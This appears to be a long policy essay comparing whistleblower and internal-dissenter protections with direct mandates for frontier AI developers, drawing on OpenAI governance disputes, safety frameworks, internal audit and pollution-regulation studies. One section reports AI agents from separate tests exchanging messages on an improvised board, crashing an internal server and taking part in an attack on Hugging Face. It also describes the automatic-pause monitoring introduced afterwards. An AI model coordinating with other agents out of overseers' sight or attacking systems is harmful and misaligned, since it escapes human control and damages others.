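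OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them. But the company could not operate without its staff, who got him reinstated by threatening to stop working. Acharya and colleagues described how subordinates can use the same threat to restrain a chief executive. Many of the employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt.

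People still disagree about whether the dispute was about safety. After an outside law firm reviewed the events, OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the cause had been a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of its work. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said later that year that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

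In testimony for the 2026 trial, Mira Murati alleged that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman falsely told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before its deployment safety board (AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). If she is right, a chief executive can keep a model from reviewers who have the authority to stop it, without overruling anyone, by persuading colleagues that the review does not apply.

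The jury also heard from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, and from a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Both suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI won, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati, because the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding as a charity.

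### The price of criticising a former employer

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up about $1.7 million.

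Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from their promises.

A company's threat to take former employees' shares can keep them quiet even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a former employee holds $1.7 million in shares and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will take them if she writes an article about it. Her expected loss from writing the article is $170,000. Whistleblower laws that deal only with dismissal would not help her, because she has already left.

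The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Six of its 13 signatories stayed anonymous. The signatories asked developers to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. Kokotajlo and the other signatories had more influence on public debate than on any particular launch. California's whistleblower protections, passed a year later, cover part of what they asked for.

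### Two disputed dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. She doubted that the company could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation absolutely false.

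Outsiders cannot tell from these statements why she lost her job. The timing is suspicious, but a senior policy officer objects to many things, so almost any dismissal will follow an objection. Trevor Murray's lawsuit against UBS depended on the same question of whether an objection led to a dismissal.

The dispute in October 2026 concerned safety research more directly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

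The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both sides could be partly right. An AI developer has good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, since a careless message could help someone steal a model. But a researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share sensitive facts every week, and a manager who wants to remove her can probably find a message that broke a rule. Clear rules, set in advance, on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the developer and the researcher. California's law would do less, because it doesn't protect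 reports made to an evaluator like METR.

### Letters that management also signs

In a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, Nolan reports.

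Signing it was therefore much safer than signing "Right to Warn", and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would oppose their own management. The signers also asked the government, rather than their employers, to act. That fits Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment. An engineer may think the whole industry should slow down and still see no point in delaying her own company's next model.

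People who agree on a general request can also differ on the specifics. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes someone who found the letter's aims for the extra time a little vague and wanted concrete work, such as better methods for understanding what happens inside models and a strong group of independent auditors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

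### Warnings that nobody recognised

The people who saw the early signs of the Hugging Face attack did not understand what they were seeing, though they apparently had the power to object. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents from separate tests were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but the team did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a security evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed the tests three days later.

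As on the Deepwater Horizon, protection from retaliation would have made little difference. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring tools that alert the safety and security teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, training or testing pauses automatically, so an employee who is unsure no longer has to persuade anyone to stop. How well this works will depend largely on who may declare an alert resolved and how many false alarms the tools produce. If the tools frequently stop harmless work, someone will soon start clearing alerts without reading them.

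### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

The results on independent oversight are the most relevant to internal dissenters. The criteria gave credit for a dedicated executive in charge of risk, but the median developer scored zero on this. Anthropic scored 75% for its scaling officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, so a safety researcher at such a company may not know whom she needs to convince.

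These scores rate documents. A company may have a strong risk officer who isn't mentioned in its framework, or a weaker one than its framework describes, as Waldman found with privacy staff. But a developer that copied the best existing practice on each point of governance would score 75%, and the median score is 20%, so most developers could improve a good deal by adopting arrangements that a competitor has already accepted.

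A framework can also weaken after a law gives it force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The older framework has an internal safety advisory group judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. The newer one contains neither provision. If California treats only the newer document as binding, an employee who sees the company ignore the advisory group may be able to report a breach of company policy, but not a breach of law.

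### Internal audit

Some of these weaknesses are hard for a safety team to expose, because the team would have to report on its own managers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that job to internal auditors, who are standard at listed companies and banks. Internal auditors report directly to the board, are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information, and usually don't take part in the decisions they check.

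Auditors could examine an AI developer's models, for instance by checking whether a test for dangerous capabilities measured what it was meant to. They could also examine the systems around a model, such as the controls on who can copy its weights, and how the company makes decisions, including who can approve a release and what happens when someone overrides an objection.

The last of these would add most to what developers already have. Outside evaluators mainly test models, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of independent checks on anything else. Suppose an auditor traces 20 safety objections from the past year and finds that 12 reached the executive who approved the launch, 5 stopped with a middle manager, and 3 have no written answer. The board can learn this without anyone having to accuse a superior. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the objections were right,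 so she can do much of this work without being an expert on AI.

Auditing decisions is also relatively cheap and does little to slow a launch, while tests of the model itself go out of date quickly and require scarce specialists. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after roughly three launches. They also discuss quarterly and continuous reviews, which would catch problems sooner but interrupt the safety team more often.

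An auditor who can read all of a company's secret information is another person a spy could steal it from. Employing auditors inside the company reduces that risk but makes them more dependent on its management, especially where a founder dominates the board. One compromise is to have a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews and gives each only the access they need.

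The proposal compares designs but does not measure their results, so the evidence for it comes from other industries and is mixed. For instance, Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors did not audit its risk department for two years. An AI developer could make a similar lapse less likely by requiring its auditors to review the safety team's authority every year and report their findings to directors who do not work for the company.

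## Does strengthening insiders work better than direct mandates?

Nobody seems to have given one group of firms a direct mandate and a similar group an empowered insider, then compared the harm each group caused. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, called research comparing punitive regulation with self-regulation "particularly lacking". The nearest evidence comes from pollution law, and none of it involves an officer who can stop the work or refuse to sign.

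### The nearest comparisons

Simpson and her team gave 161 people, mostly managers, short stories about a manager who breaks environmental law. In one story he ignores an order from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in the other he releases a toxic substance into a local waterway. The researchers randomly varied the details. Some of the companies had an anonymous hotline, while others had random audits, compulsory ethics training or a duty to report their releases every month. Some had dismissed or reprimanded an employee for a similar offence. Respondents said how likely they would be to do what the manager did. In about 70% of the 237 answers, they said there was no chance they would.

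None of these compliance measures had a significant effect. Respondents were influenced more by how badly they thought they would suffer if someone found out. Each step up a scale of legal punishment, which combined the risk and severity of arrest and lawsuits, reduced the odds of being willing to offend by 43%. Each step up a similar scale of informal punishment, such as losing a job or colleagues' respect, reduced the odds by 51%. If a manager had a 30% chance of being willing to offend, one step up the legal scale would lower it to about 20%, and one step up the informal scale would lower it to about 17%.

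The first result favours mandates backed by credible penalties, but the second gives some support to strengthening insiders. Managers are more likely to hold back if they expect a colleague to discover their offence and think less of them, and a security officer with access to the files could be that colleague. The experiment provides little evidence about stronger powers, because a hotline does not let anyone stop a discharge.

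The researchers also did not randomise the fear of punishment. People who would never dump toxins may be more inclined to believe that offenders get caught, which would make both kinds of punishment look more effective than they are. Results for most of the compliance measures were in the expected direction, so a larger sample might have shown some benefit.

Informal punishment also seemed to deter managers less when they thought the offence would help their careers. Among respondents who saw no career benefit, going from a low to a high expectation of informal punishment cut the estimated chance of offending from 31% to 6%. Among those who saw a moderate benefit, the chance fell only from 47% to 30%. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant, but it fits what we would expect, which is that informal punishment has less effect on a chief executive whose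 bonus depends on a launch.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003. All were covered by the Clean Air Act, and some had formally committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it.

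Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace ordinary enforcement. Because the facilities chose whether to make the commitment, the study cannot show what would happen if a law required all of them to make it. Still, the finding about poor records is discouraging for insider rules, since the firms that most need an internal check seem the least likely to make one work. Ellul and Yerramilli found something similar at banks.

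The most encouraging result comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007). In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk, but did not specify how much pollution a factory had to cut, or how. Using data on just over 31,000 plants, Bennear found that those covered by such a law reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste.

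A law can therefore improve results while leaving the decisions to the firm. Still, Bennear compared planning laws with no planning laws, not with a strict limit on pollution, which might have achieved more. The plants also reported their own releases, and according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. For example, a plant that discovers a leak while writing its plan might report more pollution than before even though it now releases less.

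By contrast, forcing banks to create a risk officer or committee under Dodd-Frank had no clear effect on their risk. One possible reason is that a factory manager who lists every use of a solvent often finds a cheap way to use less of it, whereas a new risk officer has to persuade traders to give up profits.

### Testing the case for insiders

The strongest argument for strengthening insiders is that they have better information than regulators, and Braithwaite's evidence from drug companies supports it. But a regulator would have far fewer AI developers to inspect than drug factories. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

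A government evaluator who worked full-time inside a developer would learn much of what the head of security knows, and the chief executive could not fire him. He would probably still hear about the leaked passwords a few days after the security team did. Insiders also don't always understand what they see. OpenAI's staff noticed their models exchanging messages before the attack on Hugging Face but missed the significance. Outside supervisors, by contrast, identified the weakness in Silicon Valley Bank's risk department well before the bank failed.

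Insiders can also adapt to new dangers without waiting for a new law. In principle this is a large advantage in AI, but the record in other fields is less impressive. Europe's qualified persons, for instance, missed the contamination in valsartan because the required tests did not cover it. People with legal powers tend to check only what the law requires. A mandate can adapt too, if the legislature lets an agency revise the standards.

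Insider rules cost the public less, at least at first. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a mandate requiring approval before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity. Suppose an agency can properly assess 10 models a year and developers submit 20. Either half of the models wait until the following year, or each gets half the scrutiny. A whistleblower law needs no such staff until somebody complains, but OSHA's whistleblower office has been shrinking while its caseload grows. Insider rules also shift much of the cost from the government to firms, as the thousands of hours spent on one study's ethics approvals show.

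The political argument for strengthening insiders, that such rules are easier to pass than mandates, is weaker than it was a year ago. California dropped compulsory audits from its bill and kept the whistleblower protections, but the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been pending since May 2025, so insider rules are not easy to pass in Congress either. Meanwhile, mandates have gained sponsors from both parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the plan behind the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the act's backers include a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

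### Testing the case for mandates

A mandate applies even when nobody inside the firm objects. A written pressure limit, for example, would have applied on the Deepwater Horizon whatever the crew believed about the well. This is probably the argument for mandates that supporters of insider rules will find hardest to answer, because a chief executive who chooses colleagues carefully may never hear an objection.

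A direct mandate still depends on someone noticing that the firm has broken it. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected. It also shows, in a formal model, that a company's pay policy can undo the effect of a fine.

Suppose breaking a safety rule would earn a company $100 million and its chief executive owns 1% of the shares, so his part of the gain is $1 million. If he expects to pay an average of $1.5 million in personal fines, he obeys the rule. But if the board raises his stake to 2%, his part of the gain becomes $2 million and he breaks the rule. The company could also insure him against the fine.

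Insider rules have this problem too, since certification depends on penalties for the officer who signs. A licence is harder to get around. However many shares the board gives the chief executive, he cannot profit from selling a model that the government has not allowed the company to release, unless he releases it illegally.

Mandates can work without depending on one person's courage if the government runs the test. If the company runs it, an engineer who finds 3 failures in 200 trials has to report them, and the head of product may ask her to adjust the prompts and try again until there are none. She then needs much the same protection as an internal dissenter. Boeing's certifiers were in this position, because the effectiveness of the FAA's mandate depended on what they told the agency.

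The evidence that enforcement works is stronger than the evidence for safety offices, but it is mixed. Simpson and colleagues describe research in which Coast Guard inspections reduced spills, and the frequency of inspections mattered more than the size of the penalties. Most studies of individual plants find that EPA monitoring and enforcement improve compliance. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers found little evidence that enforcing the Clean Water Act stopped companies from offending again. These results may also carry over poorly to AI, because no test of whether a model would deceive its developer is as reliable as sampling a river for pollution.

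### Two developers in a race

Suppose companies A and B are about to launch similar models. Each model has a fault that carries a 2% chance of serious harm and takes a month to fix. A's head of security can stop a launch, while nobody at B objects. If both companies launched on Monday, the combined risk would be about 4%.

A's head of security stops its launch, and half of A's customers go to B instead. If the danger grows with the number of users, B's launch now carries a 3% risk. Her decision made A's model safe, but three quarters of the original danger remained. It also cost A $20 million, including $8 million in income it would have earned that month and $12 million in business lost to B. At the next launch meeting, the chief executive can reasonably question whether stopping the launch was worth the money.

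Now suppose the law forbids both companies from launching a model with this fault. Neither loses customers to the other, so the delay costs A only $8 million, and the combined risk falls to zero. A's head of security no longer has to justify losing $12 million to B.

A law that gave both companies a head of security with the power to stop a launch would not affect them equally, because B could hire someone less cautious. If A's head of security would stop such a launch 80% of the time and B's 30% of the time, and they decided independently, both models would be held back only 24% of the time. A's head of security might also become less willing to use her power once she realised that B would probably launch anyway.

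The mandate helps only with faults that it covers. If the law limits password leaks and the new fault lets users copy the model's weights, the law lets both companies launch, and A's head of security is again the only obstacle. An American law also doesn't bind developers in other countries. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a collection of short stories about how AI laws could go wrong, includes one in which the United States bans most AI work. The research moves to less cautious countries, and within four years the danger is back. That ban is much stricter than the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE bills, but even a mild rule would put American companies at some disadvantage if their foreign competitors were close behind.

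It is unclear how much competition weakens cautious insiders. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and Short and Toffel found that close regulation of competitors helped firms keep their promises. But in the experiment by Simpson and colleagues, managers were no more willing to break the law when the fictional company was losing ground to foreign competitors. Breaking the law is a more serious step than refusing a voluntary delay, so managers may respond to competition mainly where the law leaves them a choice.

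### The argument in Washington

The federal bills became stricter within a few months. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced a bill requiring independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. This was the first version of the FRONTIER Act. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would add a duty of care and override state AI laws.

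A duty of care regulates the company, but it would also help internal dissenters. It generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and ignoring a warning from its own head of security is good evidence that it didn't. Ignoring her memo would therefore increase the company's legal risk. The SAFE draft could have a similar effect because, according to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. They also report that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law, and that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

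Some executives want mandates too. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If that wait were compulsory for a company and its rivals, the company's head of security could use the first 30 days to fix a fault without having to argue for a delay.

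#### Anthropic's leaked draft

A month earlier, Politico had published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. Under the bill, outside evaluators would assess each developer, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

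To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to ask a federal court for an order. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Losing those laws could matter more to a safety employee than the audits. Unless the federal law also required companies to follow their frameworks, her complaint about a skipped test would again be just a disagreement about company policy.

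Hashim acknowledged that the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The episode shows the risk of relying on a company's reputation for caution, since many people regard Anthropic as the most safety-minded of the large developers. But the leaked draft was not a final position, and Amodei's November proposals were considerably stricter.

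#### Can whistleblowers carry the burden?

Supporters of mandates tend to favor whistleblower protection but expect little from it. In their September letter, ARI and its allies put binding standards first and also asked for compulsory independent audits. Yet they cited whistleblowers' accounts, along with that summer's AI incidents, as reasons for the Senate to act. Insiders may therefore influence safety most by helping to get mandates passed, even if they never change their employers' decisions.

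Dickens, in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, describes the same route, in which protected whistleblowers expose dangerous behaviour and make politicians more willing to pass strong laws. Dickens calls the protection a "free win" but expects it to have only a small effect on the risk of human extinction. Dickens considers weak laws good but strong ones much better, and wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. These judgements concern an extreme danger, so a reader more concerned with lesser harms, such as leaked passwords, might value insiders more highly.

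Weak laws could also delay strong ones if politicians decide they have already dealt with the problem. Dickens looked for evidence on whether small steps lead to larger ones and found it inconclusive. Supporting a weak bill has little downside when it does not compete with a stronger one. The downside is greater when the bill would override state laws, as Anthropic's draft would have done.

Dickens also suspects that requiring companies to follow their published safety frameworks may lead them to publish weak ones. OpenAI's second framework, which is thinner than its first, is some evidence for this. A firm that writes its own mandate has a reason to leave out the promises that a dissenter could use.

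#### When rules get in the way

The stories about AI laws going wrong also describe how mandates themselves can endanger internal dissenters. In one, Alice works on a developer's safety team and is worried about what the company's new model can do. The regulator refuses to approve the model because it is slightly worse than the old one at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks this hardly matters, but her manager says the safety team's job is to pass the regulator's review, and tells her to work only on fixing the problem or be fired.

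Direct mandates may take up time that insiders would otherwise spend looking for new dangers. Stulz and colleagues found that the risk committees of American banks spend about half of their meeting time on regulatory tasks, and privacy officers in France and Spain put much of their effort into formal requirements. Neither finding shows that the lost time caused harm. The worry is most serious for detailed rules that go out of date, and least serious where the government employs the people who run the required tests. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to pay for compliance staff separately from the people who look for new dangers.

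*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes another way a rule can make things worse. In its model, one company develops a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular use, such as reading medical scans. If the law sets a low safety standard for the second company only, the final product can be less safe than with no law.

Suppose that without a law, the developer brings the system's safety to 6 out of 10 and the medical company improves it to 8. The law then requires the medical company to reach 7. The developer knows its customer must do the work, so it stops at 3, and the customer raises the system only to 7. In the model, a stronger standard that binds both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part.

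The model does not include whistleblowers or safety officers, so it isn't evidence that protecting them backfires. But Pernell and her co-authors suspected a similar effect at banks, where traders may have become less careful once a risk officer was there to watch for risks. In both cases, the remedy is to keep everyone who can create the danger responsible for preventing it.

### Substitutes or complements?

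A simple calculation shows how the two approaches can help each other. Suppose 100 launches are dangerous. With only an insider, she objects to half of them and management gives way to one in five of her objections, so 10 launches do not go ahead. With only a mandate, 60 of the models fail the required test, but management conceals 20 of the failures, so the government stops 40 launches.

With both measures in place, the insider reports half of the concealed failures to the regulator, which stops another 10 launches. She also objects to half of the 40 models that passed the test, and management gives way on 4 of those. The total is 54, slightly more than the 50 from adding the two separate results. Under the mandate she has a violation to report, and her reports give the regulator facts it would otherwise lack.

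Suppose instead that the mandate creates so much paperwork that she finds only half as many problems. She reports 5 concealed failures and wins 2 other arguments, so the total is 47. This is still better than either approach alone, but the mandate now partly replaces the insider instead of strengthening her. Which case is more realistic depends mainly on who does the testing and how much time the mandate leaves her.

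Legislators can also deliberately set the two approaches against each other by offering lower penalties to firms with a compliance programme. Admati and colleagues find that such discounts can increase harm. Suppose a violation earns $100 million, the fine is $300 million, and the chance of detection is 40%. The expected fine is $120 million, so the firm obeys. A new compliance office raises the chance of detection to 60%, but the law halves the fine for firms that have one. The expected fine is now $90 million, so the firm breaks the law despite being more likely to get caught. Their model concerns firms for which misconduct is already profitable, and it assumes the firm cares only about profit, whereas a strong compliance officer might refuse to cooperate. But the example is a good reason not to give a developer a legal discount merely for employing a safety team.

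Insiders need some outside rule or liability to give their objections weight. Short and Toffel's findings are the most direct evidence for combining insiders with outside rules, as Braithwaite also wanted, since self-policing worked best under close inspection. The argument for relying on insiders alone is strongest where no regulator could write a sensible rule yet, but even there the firm needs a reason to listen to them.

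The conditions below favour one approach or the other. One study tested those about inspections and poor safety records fairly directly. The rest come from individual cases or from the models.

| Condition | Approach it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can define the danger and test for it | Mandate | Management cannot argue away a clear limit |
| The danger is new and only staff have seen it | Insider | No rule covers it yet |
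| Executives are unsure or divided | Insider | A well-supported objection can change the decision |
| Management is united behind a launch | Mandate | Nobody with influence will object |
| Competitors take customers from a firm that waits | Mandate | It delays competitors with the same fault too |
| The harm falls on outsiders who cannot sue | Mandate | The firm loses little by ignoring a warning |
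| There are thousands of firms and few inspectors | Insider, with some inspections | Short and Toffel found that self-policing works better under close inspection |
| The firm has a poor safety record | Mandate | Short and Toffel found such firms less likely to keep their promises |
| Firms run and report the required tests themselves | Both | The regulator depends on honest staff, and they need protection |
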